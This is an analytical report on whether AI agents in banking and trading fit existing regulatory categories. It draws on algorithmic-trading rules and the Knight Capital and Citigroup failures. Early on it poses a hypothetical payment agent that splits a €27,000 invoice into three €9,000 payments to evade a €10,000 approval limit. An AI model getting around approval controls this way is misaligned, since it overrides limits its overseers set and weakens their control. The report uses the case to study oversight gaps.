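# When should the risks of AI agents be handled under existing regulatory categories?

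## What a regulatory category does, and the three ways to treat a new technology

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, with little or no human approval of each one. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, used a similar definition in draft guidance from June 2026. That definition covers autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Financial firms already use such systems for fraud detection and customer service, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

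When a bank deploys an agent, its supervisor (the public authority that checks whether the bank operates safely and lawfully) must say which rules apply. The supervisor can treat the agent like the bank's other technology and apply the rules the bank already follows. In the EU, the obvious existing category is ICT risk, which the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) defines, roughly, as risk arising from the use of network and information systems. Alternatively, lawmakers can decide that agents are different enough to need their own legal category.

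US regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks in the US, told its examiners not to treat AI as a "separate and distinct risk category". (Following a recent executive order, the OCC now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) It reasoned that AI can introduce, amplify or modify risks that banks already manage, including credit risk, compliance risk and operational risk (the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events). The document does not bind banks, but they usually follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder (2026) in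 *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

The Bank of England sounded less sure in a speech four months earlier. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that regulators had not built their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be necessary.

### Four things a category settles

A regulatory category is a class, defined in law or supervision, that determines who has duties, what triggers them, which controls the firm must have, and what the supervisor can see. Two officials who agree entirely about how an agent behaves can still reach different results on all four if they put it in different categories.

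Suppose a bank licenses an agent from an AI company and lets it pay suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, and releases payments of up to €10,000 without approval. It then receives an invoice for €27,000, due that day, when no manager is available to approve it. It splits the sum into three payments of €9,000 and pays on time. The supplier was owed the money and no system crashed, but the bank's approval limit no longer restricts how much the agent can pay on an invoice without approval.

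Banks could govern such a system through at least three existing processes. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as Acting Comptroller until February 2025, described them in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Banks govern the calculations of models through model risk management, the execution of software through their software development process, and purchased services through third-party risk management. Hsu argued that generative AI has features of all three because it computes outputs from inputs, it carries out tasks, and a bank usually buys it from another company.

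In the invoice case, the duty could fall on the bank, the AI company or perhaps the manager who set the limit. Financial regulation generally puts it on the regulated firm. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the EU's markets authority, ESMA, holds an investment firm fully responsible even for trading algorithms it obtains from a third party. A survey, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), finds an ambiguity because rules refer to "persons" or "firms" making decisions, and an agent may make a consequential choice that no person approved. This problem is probably smaller than it looks where a rule makes the firm answerable for its systems, but it is more serious where a rule depends on what somebody knew or meant.

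*What triggers it.* A trigger is the event or condition that makes a duty apply. Some triggers come before any harm. For example, a firm that wants to deploy a new trading algorithm must test it first. Others come afterwards, such as an outage that obliges a bank to file an incident report. A duty triggered by a breakdown may never apply to the three €9,000 payments, since nothing broke down. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) describes this kind of harm, in which an agent takes an unexpected action to achieve its assigned goal. The resulting weakness is hard to spot in real time, and the problem compounds as the agent keeps working inside the bank.

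Regulators can attach the trigger to the action instead. The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). This suits agents better, but the €10,000 limit in the invoice case was such a trigger, and the agent got around it. The FSB seems aware of the problem, since it dropped a draft guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

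The category determines which controls the firm must have. If the bank files the invoice agent under models, it will validate it by independently checking that the model is sound. If it files the agent under software, it will test each release, and if under purchased services, it will look closely at the contract and at what happens if the agent's supplier fails. These controls are all worth having, but they might not stop the three payments. That would take a control such as a daily cap on the total paid to each supplier, or a person who approves payments. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework distinguishes two forms of human control. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability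 to intervene.

In deciding how strict controls should be, the OCC looks more at the consequences and at how much authority the bank has delegated than at how advanced the technology is. It noted that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Regulatory categories come with records and reports, which affect what a supervisor can see. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that US brokers keep order audit trails, from which a supervisor can reconstruct what was ordered, when and by whom. For AI in banks, the OCC's framework describes internal reports to the bank's own management on important uses, their accountable owners, significant changes and incidents. The framework adds no notices to the authorities beyond those that other laws already require.

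The OCC also does not require banks to add up their AI risk across categories. A bank could therefore record one agent's mistake as a compliance problem, another's as a credit loss and a third's as an operational loss, and nobody would have a total for agents. A supervisor may reasonably accept this, because double reporting costs money and can confuse people, but will then learn of a pattern mainly by asking banks. In routine examinations, US examiners now ask banks about AI governance, vendors and kill switches (mechanisms that stop a system or a firm's activity at once), according to Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*.

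### Absorption, added duties and a separate category

Absorption means governing a new technology under an existing category without changing that category's definitions or duties. For example, in 2012 US bank supervisors jointly described cloud computing as another form of outsourcing, with the same basic risks, and expected banks to manage it as such.

With added duties, lawmakers keep the existing category and add requirements to it. When the EU revised its payments law in 2015, it still treated an online card payment as a payment and the firm handling it as a payment service provider. But it added a requirement that customers generally prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a password and a phone.

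A separate category is a new legal class with its own definition and duties, and usually its own registration, reporting or supervisor. An EU directive created one in 2000 for electronic money, which is prepaid monetary value stored electronically. The directive defined the product and set up a licence for companies other than ordinary banks that wanted to issue it.

Hsu's essay describes three approaches that banks might take to AI. They loosely parallel the three ways to treat a new technology, though Hsu was writing about the internal organisation of banks rather than legislation. A bank can "shoehorn" AI into existing processes, perhaps with a committee to coordinate them. It can start from a particular use, identify the frameworks that overlap there, then modify and join them. Or it can build a distinct framework for AI from first principles. Hsu did not choose among the three. He wrote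 that adoption varies too much between banks for one approach to suit them all yet.

In practice the three treatments can be hard to tell apart, especially absorption and added duties. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, is a clear case of absorption. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reminds member firms that its rules are meant to be technology neutral and continue to apply when they use generative AI. The OCC's framework is harder to classify. Formally it is absorption because, as Morrison Foerster stress, it creates no enforceable requirement. Yet it gives examiners sixteen components to consider, with illustrations specific to AI, from an agent's permitted actions to the arrangements for suspending it. A bank that expects an examiner to raise these points will probably prepare for them much as it would for a duty.

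Absorption also requires an existing category that fits the technology, and there isn't always one. In the spring of 2026, for example, a US bank could not simply classify its agent under model risk, though that category seems a natural fit for AI. Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A payment is not an estimate, and the agencies in any case excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them novel and rapidly evolving. They promised a request for information instead. The November framework partly addressed this gap by treating some model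 risk principles as instructive for agents, with adaptations.

### Why algorithmic trading is the usual precedent

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. It is the usual precedent for AI agents because its regulators faced a similar situation. Firms gave software the authority to act with real money, and the software acted faster than anyone could review. The firms were already licensed, supervised and subject to extensive rules, so regulators immediately had to choose between old categories and new ones.

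It also left behind a set of tools. EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before deployment, monitor them in real time, and apply pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market. In the US, the Market Access Rule requires brokers to have their own risk controls. Breeden drew on the same tools when she considered how to contain AI agents in markets. She suggested possible guardrails like kill switches or circuit breakers, which are rules that pause trading after a large price move.

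The trading record is also useful because it contains two quite different kinds of failure. One is a malfunction, in which one firm's system does something the firm did not intend. For example, a program malfunctions if it should sell 1,000 shares once but sends the order a thousand times. The invoice agent also malfunctioned by this definition, even though all its components worked, which suggests that "malfunction" covers more than broken software.

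An interaction failure is harm that several systems produce together although each works as designed. Imagine ten funds whose programs all sell when a share falls by 5%. The first sale pushes the price down far enough to set off the second, and so on, until the price has collapsed. An engineer who inspected any one program would find nothing wrong with it. The historical case usually cited is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour.

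There is reason to expect interaction failures among AI agents too. Agents can coordinate in harmful ways without being told to, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), which draws partly on simulations of trading programs that learn by trial and error. The agents don't have to belong to different firms. The FSB's June draft mentioned that multiple agents may interact in unanticipated ways. Ramasamy, in *Response to Consultation*, asked for a fuller treatment, pointing to firms in which AI components pass work to each other through successive stages of one workflow.

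### Two claims

The case for giving AI agents their own category depends on the claims that existing categories missed the distinctive failures of algorithmic trading and that the same will happen with agents if supervisors rely on those categories now.

Writing about agents, Hsu argues that it would be a category error to assume AI is "close enough" to existing models, software or services. Applying all three frameworks at once could still be an error if none of them deals with what is new. He gives two examples of how such errors build up. Before 2008, markets and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of repackaged mortgage securities. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the usual classes of deposit gave little warning that uninsured depositors would be the ones to run. These examples show that a bad classification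 can hide risk for years, but they cannot show that AI agents will be the next case, because neither involves a new technology acting by itself.

Hsu's more direct example is an agent told to maximise returns and given full control over its positions. It does research on the web, logs in to a brokerage site and trades. Hsu argues that existing frameworks for models, software and suppliers are not fit for this. He may be right about the agent's owner, but the order still has to pass through a broker, which has its own duties under the Market Access Rule. The broker's gateway is a control point, a place where somebody can check or stop an action before it takes effect, and it works the same way whoever or whatever sent the order.

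This is roughly why others think existing regulatory tools are enough. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, by contrast, argues that the foundations laid for algorithmic trading are inadequate for autonomous systems.

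Either claim can be true without the other. Trading rules may have missed a great deal at first and then improved, in which case agents would be covered by the improved rules. Or the old categories may have worked well for trading programs and still fail for agents, because agents differ in some way that matters. One possible difference, described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, is that agents keep memories and beliefs from one session to the next, and these can become corrupted and affect later orders without triggering any risk control. Even if both claims are true, agents may not need a separate category, since added duties might fix the same gap with less disruption.

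In this report, a category missed a failure if nobody had a duty to prevent it, if the duty existed but nothing triggered it, if the required controls could not have stopped the harm, or if the supervisor had no way to see the failure. A category did not miss a failure that happened because a firm broke a rule already binding on it. The category contained the right control but the firm did not apply it, so moving that control into a new category would not have helped.

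## How the law classified algorithmic trading

In the US, regulators largely applied the existing rules for brokers and exchanges to algorithmic trading programs. The EU has a law, in effect since 2018, that defines algorithmic trading and places specific duties on the firms that do it. The usual account, in which existing rules were simply extended to the new programs, is therefore wrong for the EU.

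### US securities markets: brokers and exchanges

Only members can send orders to a US stock exchange, and the members are registered brokers. By 2010 many brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds trade under the brokers' identifiers. Some customers' orders reached the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. The industry called this "naked" access when nobody checked the orders on the way. The broker was legally responsible for all this trading, though it might not know about it and had no way to stop it.

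In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It covers access to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading platform that isn't a registered exchange). The rule does not mention algorithms, so an order typed by hand must go through the same kinds of checks as one from a program.

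The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must manage these controls itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

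Several commenters wanted exchanges to run the checks, since an exchange could treat all its orders alike. The SEC replied that exchange checks were useful but that brokers should be responsible in the first instance. It also declined to apply the rule directly to trading firms that used alternative platforms but were not licensed as brokers. Instead, it put the duty on the licensed broker that operated the platform, so the rule covered those firms indirectly.

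The rule added duties for brokers, but those duties concern market access in general, and the SEC expected careful brokers to satisfy them largely with controls they already had. The rule therefore came close to absorbing algorithmic trading into the existing category of broker. The SEC had proposed it more than three months before the flash crash, so it was not a reaction to the crash.

Some brokers still fail to control market access properly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of examination findings, lists firms that set unreasonable limits for trading desks and customers, or relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. These firms breached an existing duty, so their failures don't show a gap in the regulatory category.

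The SEC treated the markets' own computers separately. Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, covers exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger alternative share-trading platforms and some other central institutions. These institutions must keep their systems secure and resilient, and must notify the SEC of events such as serious outages and intrusions. The regulation's category is systems resilience, much like ICT risk, and it does not generally cover the firms that send orders. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

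A FINRA registration rule is a small exception to the US pattern. Since January 2017, it has required the people at member firms who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying algorithmic trading strategies to register as securities traders. The rule is specific to algorithmic trading, but it uses a registration category that already existed.

### Why Regulation AT failed

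In futures markets, a firm that trades only with its own money may not need to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), because it holds no customer funds and handles nobody else's orders. The CFTC noted in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) that such unregistered firms were responsible for significant volumes in key contracts. By then, automated systems were on at least one side of more than 60% of all futures volume and almost 80% of currency futures volume.

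The CFTC already required futures brokers to screen orders automatically, under rules it adopted in 2012. Its new proposal, Regulation AT, would also have put duties on traders. It defined algorithmic trading and would have required unregistered firms to register if they traded this way through a direct electronic connection to an exchange. The CFTC would have classified these firms as "floor traders", a term from when people shouted orders in trading pits.

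These firms, along with existing registrants that used algorithms, would have had to limit the size and frequency of their orders and build systems for cancelling them. They would also have had to test each algorithm before use and monitor it in real time, according to a legal note that Michael Selig co-wrote. The proposal came closer than any other in the US to creating a separate category, but it did not distinguish high-frequency trading from slower kinds.

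Heath Tarbert, who chaired the CFTC when it abandoned the proposal, thought its worst feature was giving the government access to source code, which can reveal a trading firm's whole strategy. Firms would have had to keep their source code for five years and show it to CFTC or Justice Department staff on request, without a subpoena, according to Katten's *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders*. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo questioned whether the government could protect the code from data breaches, as the law firm Skadden reported in *CFTC Proposes Regulation AT for Automated Trading* (2016).

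Registration was unpopular too. The 2015 definition had no minimum trading volume, and some commenters estimated that thousands of firms might have to register. The CFTC tried to meet these objections in a supplement, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). It added a volume test and expected the revised rule to cover about 120 firms, including some that had already registered. It also reduced the layers of pre-trade controls from three (trader, broker and exchange) to two, and replaced annual compliance reports with a shorter certification.

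Commenters still said that the rules were too prescriptive, the controls overlapped, and the benefits did not justify the costs. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC specifically rejected requiring firms that held no customer money to register, allowing access to source code without a subpoena, and prescribing detailed lists of controls. Tarbert also disputed the premise that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. People can also disrupt an electronic market, for example by mistyping an order.

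The fight over source code was about government power and trade secrets, and the fight over registration was about who should need the regulator's permission to trade. Most of the opposition therefore had little to do with whether pre-trade controls work. The Commission's membership had also changed since 2015, when the commissioners approved the original proposal unanimously. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal, accepted that parts of the proposal might have gone too far but thought the rest was worth keeping. The failure of Regulation AT is weak evidence that trading algorithms needed no rules of their own, because a proposal for a new category can fail over the other requirements its drafters attach to it.

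Rostin Behnam, the other dissenter, cited Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million from a coding error in 2012. He also pointed to a reported tenfold rise in message traffic in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on dollar interest rates, in September and October 2019. The exchange responded by raising penalties and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought required message limits could have prevented the episode. A supporter of the withdrawal could reply that the exchange handled it on its own.

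On the day of the vote to withdraw, the CFTC proposed three short principles for exchanges. It adopted them in December 2020 by four votes to one, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) requires exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. Exchanges must also apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, whether a person or a program enters them, and promptly notify CFTC staff of significant disruptions.

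This was a return to something near absorption. CME and ICE, the two big US futures exchange groups, told the CFTC that the principles duplicated existing rules. Better Markets, a campaign group that wanted much tougher regulation, agreed that they did. The CFTC conceded a large overlap but argued that the older rules focused on price distortions and trading halts, while the new ones also covered problems such as excessive messages that keep other traders out. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, called the result "an incremental step".

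The CFTC also cited a 2019 staff study that found no general correlation between growth in automated trading and daily volatility. This finding somewhat supports Tarbert's view of the risks, but daily volatility is a poor measure of events that begin and end within minutes.

### How the EU moved from guidelines to a definition

European regulators also began by applying existing law to automated trading, without creating a new class of firm or activity. In 2012 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued guidelines explaining what the general duties in EU law, such as the duty to have sound systems and controls, meant for a firm that traded by computer.

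Germany went further on its own with its High-Frequency Trading Act, which took effect in May 2013. Fast traders that used only their own money had not needed a licence, the same gap that the CFTC would later try to close. The act widened the existing licensed activity of proprietary trading to include these traders, which brought them under BaFin, the German financial supervisor. It also required traders to label orders that came from algorithms. So licensing these firms was politically possible, at least when it didn't give the supervisor routine access to source code.

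The EU then wrote algorithmic trading into its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018. Article 4(1)(39) defines it as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order at all. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue.

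ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reads this definition broadly. Trading is still algorithmic if a program sets the price and a trader then approves the order, but not if the program only alerts the trader to an opportunity and the trader decides everything about the order. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. The law firm Macfarlanes warns in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that even seemingly basic order processing could fall within the definition.

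Under Article 17, a firm that engages in algorithmic trading must notify its national supervisor and the venues where it trades. The supervisor can then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits and tests. A technical standard, RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements.

The law mostly added duties for firms that use algorithmic trading. They remain investment firms, with the same kind of licence and the same supervisor as before. High-frequency trading comes closer to a separate category, because MiFID II defines it separately and requires more detailed order records. Firms that use it also lose an exemption that would let them trade their own money without a licence.

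In the Oxford thesis *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, Martins Pereira (2020) argues that the EU drew these lines badly because the definition leaves out some simple execution algorithms that carry significant risk, and the high-frequency class imposes onerous requirements on every firm in it, whatever its strategy. Martins Pereira would include all execution algorithms in the definition and abolish high-frequency trading as a regulatory category. The necessary rules would then cover any firm that trades its own money with direct access to the market. This would bring the EU's trigger for those firms closer to the American one, which depends on access. Because the thesis praises the regime's structure and proposes only small changes, it is more an argument about where to draw the boundary than a case for absorption.

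The UK kept the MiFID II rules after leaving the EU. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, had added its own expectations in 2018 in supervisory statement SS5/18. The PRA expects a firm's board to approve how the firm governs algorithmic trading, and the firm to keep an inventory of its algorithms. The statement also covers trading outside the scope of MiFID II, such as the ordinary buying and selling of currencies.

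### What an EU firm must do, step by step

Suppose a firm writes a program to buy 100,000 shares for a client at about €20 each, in slices of 500 shares.

The firm first tests the program away from its live systems. It checks that the program communicates properly with the exchange and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also stress test its trading systems with twice the peak volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. It then starts using the program within set limits, for example on the number of shares the program can trade and the venues it can use. Any material change requires new tests. According to ESMA, a material change could be a change to the program's decision rules, a new data supplier or the retraining of a machine-learning component.

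Once the program is running, every order has to pass pre-trade controls. RTS 6 requires five kinds:

- **Price collars** block orders too far from a reference price. With a 5% collar, an order at €23 would not go out.
- **Maximum order values** limit the money in one order. A cap of €50,000 would stop a mistaken slice of 5,000 shares, worth €100,000.
- **Maximum order volumes** do the same for the number of shares.
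- **Message limits** cap how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends in a given period.
- **Execution throttles** switch a strategy off after it has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff switches it on again.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who can deliberately override it. A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't lift the block alone. Any change to a hard block's limits must involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. RTS 6 makes hard blocks compulsory, while ESMA only recommends soft ones.

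Checks on single orders are not enough. Each slice of 500 shares is worth only €10,000, so it passes. If a fault reset the program's count of what it had bought, it could keep sending acceptable slices long after reaching 100,000 shares. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the whole order too, and to check the running total of the slices against them. It also warns that traders should not be able to get around a hard block by slicing a blocked order. The invoice agent got around its approval limit in the same way. RTS 6 shows that regulators had met this problem before and had a control for it, although it does not apply to paying invoices.

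While the program trades, the trader in charge and a risk function independent of that trader must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm also needs a kill switch, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality", so that if something goes wrong it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. To cancel selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. A kill switch can't undo completed trades, so the firm still owns any shares the program has already bought by mistake.

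Finally, the firm assesses itself once a year. Its risk function reviews the trading systems, algorithms and strategies, along with governance, business continuity plans and compliance with Article 17. It then writes a validation report, which senior management must approve. ESMA expects the firm to explain whether it complies with each article of RTS 6.

A firm that buys its trading program from someone else stays responsible, and ESMA says the contract should let the firm suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access must also apply its own pre-trade controls to their orders, even if the clients have controls too. This requirement is close to the US rule, so the EU places duties on both the broker that provides access and the firm that trades through it.

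How well this works in practice is less certain. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national supervisors examined pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but implementation and governance often differed and were not always robust.

DORA has since taken over part of the regime. A directive that accompanied it amended Article 17, with effect from January 2025. Trading systems must now meet DORA's requirements for resilience and capacity, and the firm's continuity plans and some of its testing must follow DORA as well. The duties to set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and avoid disorderly markets stayed in Article 17. EU lawmakers thus treated the reliability of a trading system as ICT risk but kept separate rules for what the system does in the market.

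### ESMA's treatment of AI

The February 2026 briefing is also the EU's clearest statement on AI in trading. It is not binding, and ESMA (2026) described it as a tool to help national supervisors take a harmonised approach. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and the briefing does not suggest that they should. ESMA explains how to apply the existing duties, which in effect puts AI in a category that lawmakers wrote for earlier programs.

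AI agents are fairly easy to classify under the definition because it depends on what a program decides, not how it works. An agent that chooses the price or timing of orders is doing algorithmic trading, as is a simple rule-based program that does the same. ESMA wants supervisors to look at how firms account for AI in their annual self-assessments. Firms should also consider AI when they design pre-trade controls, because the signals behind their orders may come from generative AI or from systems that learn by trial and error, often with no human involved.

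Two of the duties are harder to apply to AI. One is the duty to retest after a material change, because a system that adapts as it runs may never have an obvious moment of change. ESMA recognises this and tells firms to manage the risk that many small recalibrations add up to an untested material change, but it does not specify how much cumulative change is too much.

Compliance staff must also have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This may be hard to do for a trading agent built on a large language model, and ESMA gives no method for doing it.

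The EU's AI Act adds little here for now. It does not class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of such uses is reviewed every year. Transparency duties may apply if a system interacts directly with people.

### The rules compared

| | US securities: Rule 15c3-5 | US futures: risk principles | EU: Article 17 and RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The broker with market access | The exchange | The firm that trades by algorithm, and the firm that gives clients electronic access |
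| Trigger | Access to an exchange or alternative platform | Electronic trading on the exchange; for notices, a significant disruption | A program determines any parameter of an order; for new tests, a material change |
| Required controls | Limits on credit, capital, price and size; checks for duplicates | Exchange rules and pre-trade controls, reasonably designed | Testing, five pre-trade controls, live monitoring, kill switch |
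| What the supervisor can see | Reviews and certificates in the broker's files | Notices of significant disruptions | Notice that the firm uses algorithms; strategies, limits and tests on request |

The regimes are most alike in their pre-trade controls. An order with an absurd price should fail a check in New York or Frankfurt, however the law classifies the trading that produced it. The regimes differ more in what they require before an order exists. EU law requires a firm to test its algorithm and disclose that it uses algorithms, while the US rules in the table mainly put duties on the brokers and exchanges that handle the orders. An EU supervisor can therefore list the firms under its authority that have reported algorithmic trading, but the SEC and CFTC have no equivalent register under these rules.

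A drawback of the EU's approach is that its definition needs continued clarification. Eight years after MiFID II took effect, ESMA was still explaining what counts as an algorithm and what counts as a strategy. Some firms treated many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others might claim to have thousands, so supervisors could not easily compare them.

None of the three regimes sets numerical values for a firm's price or size limits. The SEC requires "reasonably designed" controls, the CFTC leaves the choice to exchanges subject to a similar standard, and ESMA lets firms set limits according to their own appetite for risk. A firm can therefore have every required type of control and still set its limits too loosely to stop a disastrous order.

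## Failures inside one firm: Knight Capital and Citigroup

Handling risks under existing regulatory categories should work best when a single firm's system malfunctions. The firm already has a licence, a supervisor and a duty to control its own orders, and it can repair the fault on its own. The failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 are good tests because supervisors investigated both and published detailed findings.

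### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight was a US broker whose own and customers' trades made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on August 1.

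According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code. The change left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, and Knight did not retest it. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

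Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight had a chance to catch this before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

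Over the next 45 minutes, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and sent millions of child orders. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have stopped very few of them.

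When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had no procedures for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, which searched for the fault while the router kept trading. During the incident, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

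By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on which side of the trades they were on.

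### What the Market Access Rule required of Knight

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, though some parts took effect only that November. The SEC found that Knight had violated nearly every main element of the rule.

| The rule required | Knight had |
|---|---|
| Controls that block orders once the firm passes a preset capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, with no link to the systems that sent orders |
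| Controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but none that compared the orders leaving it with those entering |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls work | Reviews that never considered a fault in the router |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

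The missing capital control probably mattered most, because it would have worked whatever was wrong with the code. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. Knight had no automatic block and relied on a screen that showed positions after the trades were made. The screen lagged when trading was heavy, gave no alerts, and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Yet Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since it already had one for certain strategies of one trading group when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

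Knight also received a warning the previous year. In October 2011, one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The existing regulatory category clearly fit the main charges, since the rule expressly required automatic capital limits and checks for duplicate orders, but Knight applied the rule badly.

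The charge about installing code is less clear-cut. The SEC based it on the rule's general requirement for controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, rather than on a specific duty to check new software. A broker could reasonably complain that it learned what this required only after Knight's controls failed, though few brokers would argue that leaving live servers unchecked was reasonable.

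### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Citigroup's error started with a person. A client had asked the bank's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the resulting risk, a trader planned to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets, reconstructed what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024).

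The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have displayed the basket's value. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of –1, and the field showed –58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

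At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of them at once. The list included a warning about the value of the whole basket, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. Another window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The money went as follows:

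| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders that were too large | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
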